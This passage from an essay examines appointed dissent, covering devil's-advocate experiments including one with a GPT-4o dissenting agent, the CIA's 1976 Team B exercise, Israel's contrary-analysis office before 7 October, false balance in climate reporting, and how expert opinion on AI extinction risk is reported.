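None of these experiments compared an appointed advocate with a real dissenter on a question with a right answer. The experiments that compared the two measured thoughts, solutions, searches for information and willingness to drop a losing option. The pilot experiment measured correct choices but had no devil's advocate. Concluding that real dissenters make groups more accurate than appointed advocates do therefore means combining two bodies of evidence, which is reasonable but leaves room for error.

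Nemeth's experiments also involved no real group discussion. Her participants read from a script, which kept the arguments identical but meant that nobody could ask the dissenter a question and judge the answer. An able devil's advocate or a sincere dissenter might do much better in a conversation. The two German studies are the closest to replications of her finding, and their results only partly match it.

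Fjermestad notes that most subjects in laboratory studies of structured opposition were students with no stake in the result. The 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues is an exception, and Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied middle managers who worked on strategic planning. But in real organisations, dissenters risk their careers, and colleagues remember who opposed them.

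De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of conflict in teams and found that more disagreement about the task usually went with worse performance and lower satisfaction. Their data are mostly correlations, so poor performance may have led to the disagreement rather than the reverse. Even so, the finding is a reason for caution in applying results from a one-hour experiment among strangers to people who have to go on working together. The link was weaker where disagreement about the task didn't come with personal dislike, but someone who takes a position to balance a debate can't easily control whether dislike develops.

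### When a language model dissents

In recent experiments, researchers have given the unpopular role of devil's advocate to a language model, which doesn't risk harming its career by dissenting. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 Koreans into 24 groups of four. Three members of each group played seniors and one played a junior, and the seniors could decide whether the junior earned a bonus. The instructions led the seniors to favour a safe option and the junior a bold one. In an online chat, each group spent 20 minutes discussing which employee to promote and 20 minutes discussing which contractor to hire.

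One of the two discussions had no AI. In the other, half the groups had a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. The remaining groups had the same system with a private channel for the junior. If the junior sent it an objection, it rephrased the objection and posted it as its own. Everyone knew that an AI was taking part, but only the junior knew about the private channel. Afterwards the juniors answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

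| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI argued on its own | AI also relayed the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI that argued on its own made the juniors more satisfied, and some said they felt less alone, but it did not make them feel significantly safer. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported the same pattern for 48 people in 12 groups. The juniors' safety scores with the AI are identical in the two papers, so both probably describe the same groups, and the later paper doesn't count as a second confirmation.

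The private channel was supposed to protect the juniors, but it left them feeling less safe and more excluded. Their objections were sincere, but the seniors heard them as an AI playing its part. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors then watched the group ignore their arguments. By contrast, listeners in Nemeth's experiments took scripted objections seriously because they thought a person meant them.

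A current model would probably argue better than GPT-4o, and some participants did complain that GPT-4o's questions had little to do with their discussion. But several seniors discounted its messages because of where they came from, and better arguments wouldn't necessarily change that. One senior in the earlier report found the AI useful at first for prompting thought, then increasingly ignored it.

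The experiment had only 12 juniors in each AI condition, and its tasks had no right answer, so it can't show whether the AI helped anyone choose well. Across all conditions, the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. An artificial devil's advocate may make a minority more comfortable without giving it more influence, and an organisation could mistake that comfort for influence.

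### What the practice does to the advocate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and the dangers of AI, objected to the practice for a different reason in *Against Devil's Advocacy* (2008). He was responding to a story by the philosopher Michael Ruse, whose friend, the biologist Richard Dawkins, had called him a creep for arguing in a public discussion for a position he didn't hold. Ruse thought Dawkins was being rigid, since philosophers often defend such positions to stimulate debate or to see how far an idea will go. Yudkowsky sided with Dawkins. He thought that people who practise arguing for any position become good at finding reasons for a conclusion they have already chosen, and can use the same skill to protect their own mistakes.

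He had explained the underlying problem a year earlier in *The Bottom Line*. One of two closed boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B pays a clever arguer to make the case for it. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in box B, then fills the space above with every sign that points that way. All the signs may be real. But the arguer would have written the same last line if the diamond had been in the other box, so that line is no evidence of where it is. The same thing happens when someone decides what to believe and then looks for support.

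In experiments by Melnikoff and Strohminger, people became more convinced of a view after being assigned to defend it, which suggests that devil's advocates may not stay as detached as they expect to.

The best reply is that in a well-run group the advocate doesn't decide the group's conclusion. The clever arguer's conclusion is worthless as evidence, but other people can still check the signs on the page. If a second arguer lists the signs that favour box A, someone who reads both pages knows more than someone who reads neither. Appointed opposition is meant to work this way, and the groups in the management studies did make better recommendations with it. The reply depends on readers knowing that an advocate wrote the page, so that they look for what it leaves out.

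People can also use advocacy on themselves, provided they argue against what they have already decided. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose analysts research a stock and decide to buy it, then spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong. They also have to answer questions about it. Although she distrusts role-playing, Nemeth calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent". Unlike the clever arguer, who looks for reasons to believe what suits him, these analysts look for reasons to give up something they want, and they can still cancel the purchase.

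Neither version of the reply applies to Ruth. Her neighbours don't know that she is acting as an advocate, and they take her 1% for the conclusion of an honest inquiry into the records. She could get the benefits of both by writing the case for the dam's safety, labelling it as advocacy, and giving her own estimate of 10% at the end.

Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recommend enlarging the appointed opposition through "red teaming", in which whole teams try to defeat each other. The CIA set a rival team against its own analysts in 1976. Nemeth doubts that such contests can supply what role-players lack. But an organisation can fill a team with people who already hold the opposing view, and then it has to deal with their biases.

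## The CIA's Team B exercise of 1976

Each year in the 1970s, the American intelligence agencies wrote a joint forecast of Soviet nuclear forces for the president and senior officials. CIA staff drafted most of this National Intelligence Estimate, and agencies that disagreed, such as Air Force Intelligence, could add a dissent. By 1975 some influential readers thought the estimates had understated Soviet ambitions for a decade. They persuaded the CIA to let outsiders with a more pessimistic view examine the same secret evidence and write a rival report.

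### Why critics thought the estimates too mild

The critics could point to the estimators' poor record. In 1964 the estimators wrote that they didn't expect the Soviet Union to try to match the United States in long-range missiles and bombers, and they repeated this for the next four years. But the Soviet Union passed the United States in land-based missiles in 1969, and in missiles and bombers together in 1973. The United States kept a large lead in warheads because it had begun fitting several to each missile. Still, Raymond Garthoff, who had once worked on the estimates, wrote in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the estimators' reluctance to expect parity was difficult to understand.

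The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), traced the exercise to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose outside advisers included the physicist Edward Teller. In August 1975 the board's chairman asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis". The CIA's director, William Colby, suggested that the board first examine an estimate the agencies were writing. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed.

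### How the board chose the competitors

The outsiders, known as Team B, worked in three panels. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another studied the strength of Soviet air defences. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, studied Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to this third panel.

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) openly describes the panel's task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimators thought. Nobody set up a panel to examine whether Soviet aims were milder. The report says Team B's members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take "a more somber view". The members included Daniel Graham, a retired head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and the advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense.

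The members believed what they argued, so they were closer to Amos than to Ruth, and this avoided the weakness of acted dissent in the laboratory. The people who picked them did the counterweighting. But able experts can usually make a good case for something they already believe, so when the panel answered yes, the board learned little about whether the case was true.

The panel had twelve weeks, and its members admitted that their report suffered from the haste. The panel worked separately from the agencies' analysts, and the two sides met formally three times. The Senate committee found real give-and-take on the technical questions but little on Soviet objectives, where the agencies had sent relatively junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents.

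### Two pictures of Soviet aims

The panel mainly accused the estimators of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders had the attitudes American leaders would have had in their place. Americans generally thought that nuclear war was mutual suicide and that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring an attack. The panel said the estimators had assumed that Moscow agreed. Satellites and listening stations showed them which weapons the Soviet Union was building but not why, and they had inferred the reasons from American ideas.

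The panel relied more on Soviet military writing, Russian history and the nature of the Soviet state. It concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, wanted superiority in every branch of the military, and might within ten years feel strong enough to challenge the West directly.

The official estimate of December 1976 was less stark than Team B's. CIA drafters wrote that the Soviet Union was striving for forces that would leave it better off than the United States if war came, but they didn't say whether Soviet leaders thought this was realistic. The State Department's analysts dissented, saying that Soviet leaders did not see winning a nuclear war as a practical aim. The military services also dissented, saying that Soviet leaders did see it as one.

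The panel's view already had defenders inside the government. Garthoff shows that the Air Force had been dissenting along these lines since about 1960. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported the panel, replied that until recently the agencies had confined such dissents to little footnotes. If he was right, the hawkish view had been easy to miss, and printing it prominently might have fixed that without a new panel.

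### What later evidence showed

Some of the panel's claims were specific enough to check.

| Subject | Official analysts | Team B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | CIA: mainly for targets in Europe and China | Could reach the United States; perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 built by then, for regional use |
| SS-16 mobile long-range missile | A small programme | Would continue apace, and the Soviets could convert shorter-range SS-20s into SS-16s | No SS-16 entered service, and nobody converted an SS-20 |
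| Finding American missile submarines | Little chance of success within ten years | The chance was not zero, and new detection systems might already be in use | The threat did not appear |
| Military spending | Civilian needs would limit it | No sign of such limits, then or in the foreseeable future | Leaders had just cut back the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

Garthoff judged that virtually all the panel's criticisms of the estimate were wrong, and that these errors always overstated the threat. He was not neutral, since he had spent years arguing against alarmist readings of Soviet policy. But Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet defence adviser, and reached similar conclusions about the missiles.

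Team B's technical panel increased the agencies' existing overestimate of Soviet missile accuracy. In 1974 the agencies believed that half the warheads on the newest Soviet missiles would land within about 470 metres of their targets. The panel argued that the missiles were more accurate, and after 1976 the estimators generally assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700 metres. By the usual formula, the threat a warhead poses to an underground silo falls with the square of its miss distance, so a missile that missed by 700 metres was only about a third as dangerous to a silo as one that missed by 400.

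The Senate committee had singled out the technical panels for praise because the two sides had listened to each other. They probably did listen, but neither side had the Soviet test results, and they couldn't get them by debating, however fairly.

Podvig also found nothing in the documents to suggest that Soviet leaders were aiming for a first strike. They spent heavily on making their missiles able to survive an attack, and he thinks the inertia of the military industry drove most of the buildup. A study sponsored by the Pentagon official Andrew Marshall, who had briefed Team B in 1976, reached a similar conclusion about the industry's role. According to the summary published by History News Network, the study's researchers thought American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness because they misunderstood that role.

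### Which criticisms held up

The same study partly supports the panel. American officials had come to play down the chance that Soviet commanders would strike first in a crisis if they thought an attack was coming, whereas Team B had warned that the commanders would be ready to do so. This warning was useful, although being ready to strike first in a crisis differs from planning to start and win a war.

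Garthoff accepts that mirror-imaging was a fault. In 1960 the estimators expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 250 medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it deployed 709. The estimators had concentrated on weapons that could reach America, whereas Soviet planners also had to think about the American and allied forces stationed near their borders. He points out that the panel's supporters overlooked this example, which showed that the Soviet Union was worried about its own region.

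The panel was also right that the agencies had underestimated Soviet military spending. New evidence showed that the 1970 budget had been twice their figure. The panel took this as proof of Soviet determination, but paying double for the same weapons could also mean that Soviet factories were inefficient.

The agencies came close to the panel's view on mutual assured destruction, the idea that peace depends on each side being able to destroy the other even after being attacked. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2023), an online copy of a January 1977 estimate with the same title as the panel's report, they agreed that the Soviet Union had not accepted this idea. Garthoff thinks the panel went too far in claiming that there was no evidence of Soviet leaders accepting it.

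The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the exercise by arguing that mirror-imaging and other faults the panel identified still affect American assessments. That may be true, but a critic can correctly identify the bias in an estimate and still produce a worse estimate.

The panel also demanded more evidence from the estimators than from itself. It complained that they offered no evidence for their belief that Soviet leaders thought superiority was out of reach. Yet when the panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had put its research on detecting submarines to use, it suggested that some systems might already be operating undetected. This reasoning confirmed the threat whether or not a system was found.

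### What the Senate committee concluded

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought it legitimate for outsiders to review the estimates, and found the official treatment of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful. But it wrote that the choice of members for the panel on objectives meant "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". It recommended that future panels represent a broad range of opinion rather than a single perspective, "whether 'hard' or 'soft'". It added that the agencies' own analysts had never all been "doves", though the contest made them appear so.

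Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that a panel meant to find out why past estimates had been wrong should naturally consist of people who had disagreed with them. He said a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited people who had doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that proved not to exist.

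Moynihan's defence is reasonable, since a critic doesn't have to be balanced if the judge is. But the committee did not try to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. This was the best point in the dispute, although the evidence needed to determine which side was right was still in Moscow.

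### Leaks, estimates and policy

Details of the exercise reached the press several times in 1976, against Bush's instructions, and the Senate committee couldn't establish who was responsible. On 26 December the *New York Times* reported a claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around by 180 degrees, which the committee called incorrect. In a covering letter to the estimate, since declassified, Bush denied that pressure from Team B had shaped the agencies' judgments, though he still considered the experiment worthwhile.

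Scholars disagree about how much the panel directly affected the estimates. Garthoff considers the effect small. The CIA's wording on Soviet aims became more cautious and equivocal, and the panel encouraged the Air Force's dissenters, but by 1980 the CIA's text again described rough parity and mutual deterrence. Podvig attributes more influence to the panel, partly because of the change to the accuracy figure.

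Some CIA staff had lost patience with the subject. Two days before the committee published its review, the agency's *SSCI Statement on A/B Team* (1978) was sent to colleagues by its writer, who called it "a dead horse which has shown no improvement with age".

Team B had more influence outside the agency. Moynihan observed that within about a year its view of Soviet intentions had gone from heresy to respectability. Some of its allies campaigned against arms control through the Committee on the Present Danger, a private pressure group. Politicians began to say that a "window of vulnerability" would open in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles could supposedly destroy about 90% of America's land-based missiles. This fear helped bring about the MX missile and the Trident II submarine missile. Podvig calculates that it took until 1991 for Soviet forces to barely reach the capability American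 analysts had credited them with a decade earlier.

Pipes was proud of the change in American thinking, and in *Team B* (1986) he said the episode helped explain how the United States had moved away from relying on mutual assured destruction. Arms Control Wonk (2012) was more critical, calling the panel's report the turning point between estimates that were too low in the 1970s and too high in the 1980s. Team B doesn't deserve all the credit or blame, since other people were making the same case and the Soviet buildup was real. But nobody had set a point at which the correction should stop, and the panel's claims remained influential after the estimates had become too high.

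Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C". Ten years after Team B warned of a coming confrontation, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament. Neither team had prepared officials for a Soviet Union that would weaken and look for a way out of the arms race.

### Israel's permanent office for contradiction

Israel had taken a different approach two years before Team B. In October 1973, its military intelligence misread Egypt's intentions, and Egypt attacked by surprise on Yom Kippur. Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas* explains that military intelligence set up a Department of Control on the recommendation of the committee that investigated the failure. The department's staff check and contradict the assessments of other branches. Israelis often call the department Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true".

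Team B was a temporary group of outsiders who shared one view and looked for evidence that a particular threat was greater than officials thought. The Israeli office is permanent and staffed by insiders. They have to oppose the prevailing assessment whether it is too alarmed or too calm, which should keep them from pushing one way after opinion has changed. But as with any appointed critic, readers can't easily tell when the staff are really worried.

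This may have mattered in 2023, when most Israeli officials believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that the head of the office challenged this belief four times in the three weeks before the attack of 7 October, in notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and at intelligence meetings on 26 and 27 September. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

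The report quotes a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had good reason to stress his foresight. But the notes are dated and went to many recipients, so an inquiry could check them. As reported, he predicted a confrontation and its motive, but not the mass invasion that followed.

Sincere dissenters fared no better. In late September or early October, an intelligence sergeant wrote to senior officers that Hamas's attack plan was no longer only on paper. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's reply to her warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* (Swan, 2026) reported in September that the military had dismissed an officer who allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary". Nemeth's sincere dissenters argued with equals, whereas the sergeant was writing to her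 superiors. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* blames a hierarchy that lacked respect for women and junior staff and suppressed dissent.

It also reports that intelligence staff passed around individual reports without fitting them into a wider picture. The head of the contrary office had an explanation of why Hamas might attack, and the sergeant had signs of how it might do so. Each would have made the other more convincing, but it seems nobody put them together.

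Official inquiries have described the failure in similar terms. A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 military investigations and listed six causes in November 2025. According to Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, these included a mistaken view of Hamas and a failure to engage with its invasion plan, which Israeli intelligence had obtained and called "Jericho Wall". The panel also faulted the Intelligence Directorate for issuing no early warning, according to Israel National News. One of the directorate's offices had been circulating a warning for weeks, but the official assessment had not changed.

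Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* describes a later review, led by the retired general Roni Numa, of how officers handled the plan. The review covers the military but not political leaders, who also received the September notes. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, found that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack.

### What both cases needed

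Team B gained an audience although its arguments had not passed a test. The board and Bush had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, which readers could have compared line by line, but its members spent much of their effort criticising older estimates. Moynihan proposed a fair standard, which was how well each line of argument had predicted and explained recent events. By that standard, the estimators had done badly as of 1978, because they had missed the growth in Soviet missiles, and by the mid-1980s the panel had done badly too. If both sides had given dated forecasts with probabilities for the same questions, officials could have checked them as Soviet factories built far fewer Backfire bombers than the panel expected.

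The Israeli office had a testable claim and a wide distribution list, but apparently nobody had to respond to the claim. Readers could have been required to write down which facts would change their minds, and someone could then have compared those facts with reports from the sergeant and the soldiers watching the border. This would have taken less courage than overruling the official assessment and cost much less than a general mobilisation.

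Readers who must answer every contrary paper will also need to know how often the office is right. The September notes became famous because of what happened in October. The office has contradicted official assessments since 1974, so it has probably raised many false alarms, and an army can't mobilise for all of them. Without a public count of how often it was right and wrong over those fifty years, outsiders can't tell whether its officers saw something their colleagues had missed or whether the opposite of the official view just happened to be true that year.

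## News coverage that gave climate sceptics equal weight

Readers of Team B's report could learn that the board had chosen the authors for their views, but newspaper readers seldom learn how a reporter chose the people in a story. In the 1990s, many Americans read articles that paired a scientist who thought people were warming the climate with one who didn't, and could easily have concluded that scientists were evenly divided. This is false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided.

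### A rule of fairness

False balance comes from a respectable rule that reporters covering a significant dispute should find a legitimate spokesperson for each side and give them roughly equal attention. The rule suits an election, where voters decide who is right. In science reporting, it also saves work. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes earlier researchers who called balance a substitute for checking claims, which a typical reporter has neither the time nor the expertise to do.

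The Boykoffs searched four leading American newspapers for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and read a random sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming.

| How the story treated human causes | Share of the 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Gave them and purely natural causes roughly equal attention | 53% |
| Presented both sides but stressed human causes | 35% |
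| Presented both sides but stressed doubt about human causes | 6% |
| Presented only human causes | 6% |

They compared the stories with the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, and judged that stories presenting both sides but stressing human causes came closest to the science. Most stories in 1988 and 1989 had stressed human causes. Balanced stories became the most common kind from 1990, as the issue became political and a small group of sceptics began to appear regularly in the news. The coverage therefore became more doubtful about human causes while the IPCC was growing more confident.

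Some industry opponents of climate policy were trying to bring this about. In 1998 the press obtained a draft plan by a group of them who had met at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington. They proposed to recruit scientists who shared their views, train them in public relations, and measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. As with Team B, the counterweighters would have been the recruiters, not the scientists, who already held these views. The plan needed few scientists, because under the rule of balance one available sceptic can supply the second side for any number of stories.

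The 53% needs some care because the IPCC finding the Boykoffs cite, of a "discernible" human influence, comes from a 1996 report. A balanced story from 1991 may have been fairer to the knowledge of the time than one from 2001. The Boykoffs also counted how the papers covered what to do about warming. They found that 78% of the relevant stories gave balanced attention to different courses of action, from voluntary to mandatory, and treated this as a further bias. A blog post, Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that the study fails to separate what the science says from what people ought to do. The objection is fair, because climate scientists can show that emissions warm the planet, but the choice between voluntary and mandatory limits also depends on costs and on how much people care about the future.

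Balanced coverage later became much less common. For *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues read 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% presented people as the main cause, 6% gave both sides equal credence, and 4% denied or played down the human contribution. The later study included letters and editorials, which the first had left out, but that can't account for a fall from 53% to 6%. At the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which appear in both studies, the later shares of balanced articles were 7% and 4%.

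Accuracy ranged from 82% in 2010, after hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, to 96% in 2015. It varied more between newspapers than between years. In Canada, 97% of the *Toronto Star*'s articles reflected the scientific consensus, compared with 71% of the *National Post*'s. McAllister and colleagues noticed that other researchers were still citing the 2004 study as evidence of a current problem, and asked them to stop. They also warned that opponents of climate policy had largely moved from denying the science to attacking particular policies, which this kind of count doesn't measure.

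### What people infer from two speakers

Counting newspaper articles doesn't show what readers concluded from them. Koehler (2016) tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, using real polls of leading American economists. In one poll question, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% disagreed. In another, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. About 400 Americans each saw the results for one question. Some saw only the percentages. Others also read a comment from one economist on each side, and knew that Koehler had chosen one from each.

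The comments made little difference where the economists were divided. Where nearly all of them agreed, people who read the comments thought there was less agreement, and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy, even though they had the exact figures in front of them. Koehler had found much the same with film critics. The effect was modest, but larger when people had to rate each comment before judging the critics' overall opinion. A viewer who watches two people argue on television probably follows them at least that closely.

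Koehler suggests several explanations without choosing between them. People may not fully account for how the comments were selected. They may divide opinion into two camps and assume the camps are similar in size. Or seeing two experts disagree may make them unsure about the whole subject.

Inviting speakers in proportion to expert opinion may not avoid the problem. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this approach in three experiments with 887 people, nearly all of them German students. Participants watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease, with either three defenders of the vaccine and three opponents, or five defenders and one opponent. In every experiment the discussion made participants less willing to get vaccinated, and the five-to-one panel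 did no better than the even one. About 80% of those asked could say exactly how many defenders had been on the panel, so most had noticed its makeup.

Having a defender answer the opponent's claims helped considerably. Having students read an explanation of false balance beforehand also helped a little, whether or not anyone answered. The experiments measured attitudes to the vaccine, and the students might still have correctly judged how many experts supported it.

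### Telling people the true split

About 97% of climate scientists who publish on the subject agree that people are causing global warming. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, asked 714 Americans to estimate that figure. Some participants first read a mock news article that gave contrarian scientists as much space as mainstream ones, and some of that group read a short text before the article.

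| What people read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Neither article nor text | 69% |
| The balanced article | 64% |
| An explanation of false balance, then the article | 70% |
| The 97% figure, then the article | 86% |
| The figure and the explanation, then the article | 84% |

The balanced article lowered the estimate of scientific agreement by five points, and knowing the true figure raised it by much more. But people who had just read both the article and the 97% figure still gave an average estimate of 86%. Cook and colleagues had no group that read the figure without the article, so their results don't show how much of the remaining gap the article caused. Koehler made that comparison using agreement among economists. All the participants knew how the economists were split, but those who also read two comments thought agreement was weaker.

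The correction can also come after people have read the contrarian view. In three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp (2022), contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a mainstream view appeared beside them and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. The drop disappeared among people who then read a statement of where the weight of evidence lay, and some estimates rose. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* quotes the researchers' conclusion that such a statement lets journalists include fringe voices without making a consensus look like a controversy.

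Correcting people's impression of what experts think may not change their own opinions much. In Cook's experiment, the balanced article had no measurable effect on whether people accepted climate change or supported policies against it, although Cook and colleagues cite an earlier study that did find such effects. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024) found that telling people how far experts agreed about vaccination raised their estimates of that agreement by about ten points, but did not find that this made them more supportive of vaccination.

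In 2011 a review for the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, suggested that some of the broadcaster's science coverage suffered from false balance. The Trust later asked journalists to find out where the weight of scientific agreement lay and make it clear to audiences. The BBC also ran workshops where, according to PsyPost, staff learned that including a wide range of views can itself create a false balance. Still, in 2018 a BBC local radio station invited a Green Party campaigner to debate a climate sceptic on whether climate change was real. When he refused, the station found someone else and held the debate.

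The Trust's advice was sound but incomplete, judging by the evidence above. A reporter who follows it and still interviews one person from each side will leave some listeners with the wrong impression.

### What one more voice does

Suppose a resident of Ruth's town watches a programme about the dam. Beforehand, she thinks it equally likely that 10% of engineers consider the dam safe and that 50% do, so her best guess is 30%. The programme has one engineer on each side. If she assumes that the producer picked two engineers at random, this line-up is nearly three times as likely if 50% of engineers consider the dam safe as it is if 10% do (a 50% chance against 18%). Her best guess should therefore rise to about 39% before either engineer has given a reason. If she knew that the producer always invites one of each, she should learn nothing from the line-up. The line-up still affected people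 in Koehler's experiment, although they knew how it had been chosen.

A counterweighter who speaks in public therefore changes two beliefs. Ruth means to lower her neighbours' estimate of the danger, but she also leads them to think that someone who has read the records puts it at 1%. If two friends do the same, the neighbours will think a faction holds that view, when possibly nobody does. Residents who can't judge the records themselves will rely on how informed opinion seems to divide, so this second belief may influence them more than anything Ruth says about drainage.

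The same effect can make people's picture of opinion more accurate if they had underestimated the minority, as readers of the American estimates may have done when dissents on Soviet aims appeared only in footnotes. Sincere dissenters who get too much airtime can also mislead people, but a careful reporter can correct this by counting how many people hold each view. Counterweighters make that count wrong, because a reporter will count them as holding the view they argue for.

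### Whether AI risk is a similar case

The Boykoffs could call coverage biased because they had the IPCC's reports to compare it with. The nearest equivalent for AI risk is a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses that survey as its benchmark. The survey asked 1,321 of the researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their answers ran from 0% to 100%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave high answers.

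Researchers may have changed their minds since 2023, because AI has advanced very quickly, but even then they were not in two camps. About two thirds thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A programme that invited those two would present real expert opinions but leave out the range where most researchers are. It would make researchers look divided into two camps, which is a different distortion from that of climate coverage, where a small minority was made to look like half the profession.

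It also matters whom a reporter asks. The audience at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a median near 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, probably in part because worried people were more likely to come. Asking a chatbot would give a different impression again. In the November 2026 study, 241 language models answered the survey question with a median of 10%, and nine tenths of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Readers of such an answer could easily miss how much human experts disagree.

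Calling coverage falsely balanced assumes that the question is settled, or at least that one side has a much stronger case. Scientists have measured the warming of the climate and tested rival explanations of it. Human extinction from AI would happen at most once, no agreed test can show in advance how likely it is, and skilled forecasters disagree about it. It also isn't clear whose opinion should count. Field found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, which gives worried people a reason to discount low estimates, but sceptics can reply that people often go into AI safety because they were already frightened. So giving a worried researcher and a sceptical one equal time isn't plainly a distortion, provided the reporter also says how widely other researchers disagree. An article would still be wrong if it implied that hardly any researchers take extinction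 seriously, or that most expect it.

Each camp has accused the other of overstating its expert support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race to build AI far more capable than people, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. If that is right, a reporter who pairs a worried scientist with a dismissive one is repeating the mistake reporters made with climate sceptics in the 1990s. Part of the evidence is that 38% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is a remarkably large minority, but agreement among climate scientists reached 97%. A median of 5% would make a consensus only if nearly everyone had given a figure that high and agreed that a 5% chance of extinction is significant.

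Sceptics say the risk of extinction from AI gets more attention than its support among researchers justifies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of one survey promotes the idea it asks about, and relays critics' worry that speculation about the future distracts people from harms such as discrimination. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, in which thousands of researchers wrote about AI in their own words. Their worries were "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded than the extinction narratives suggest". The two surveys are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still write about misinformation or jobs when asked what worries them.

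AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers some of the criticism of its survey. Researchers gave similar answers to four versions of the extinction question, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the other. Since all four versions ask about extinction, this doesn't fully answer the objection to the framing. Of those who answered anything, 95% stayed to the last page, which shows that worried people didn't outlast the others, but not what the researchers who ignored the invitation think.

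Inkstain's complaint about the climate study also applies here. Even if every researcher put the risk at 5%, some would want to halt development and others would think the benefits worth the risk. A reporter who treated opposition to a halt as a fringe view because most experts admit some risk would repeat the Boykoffs' mistake about climate policy.

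## Experiments that exposed people to the opposing side

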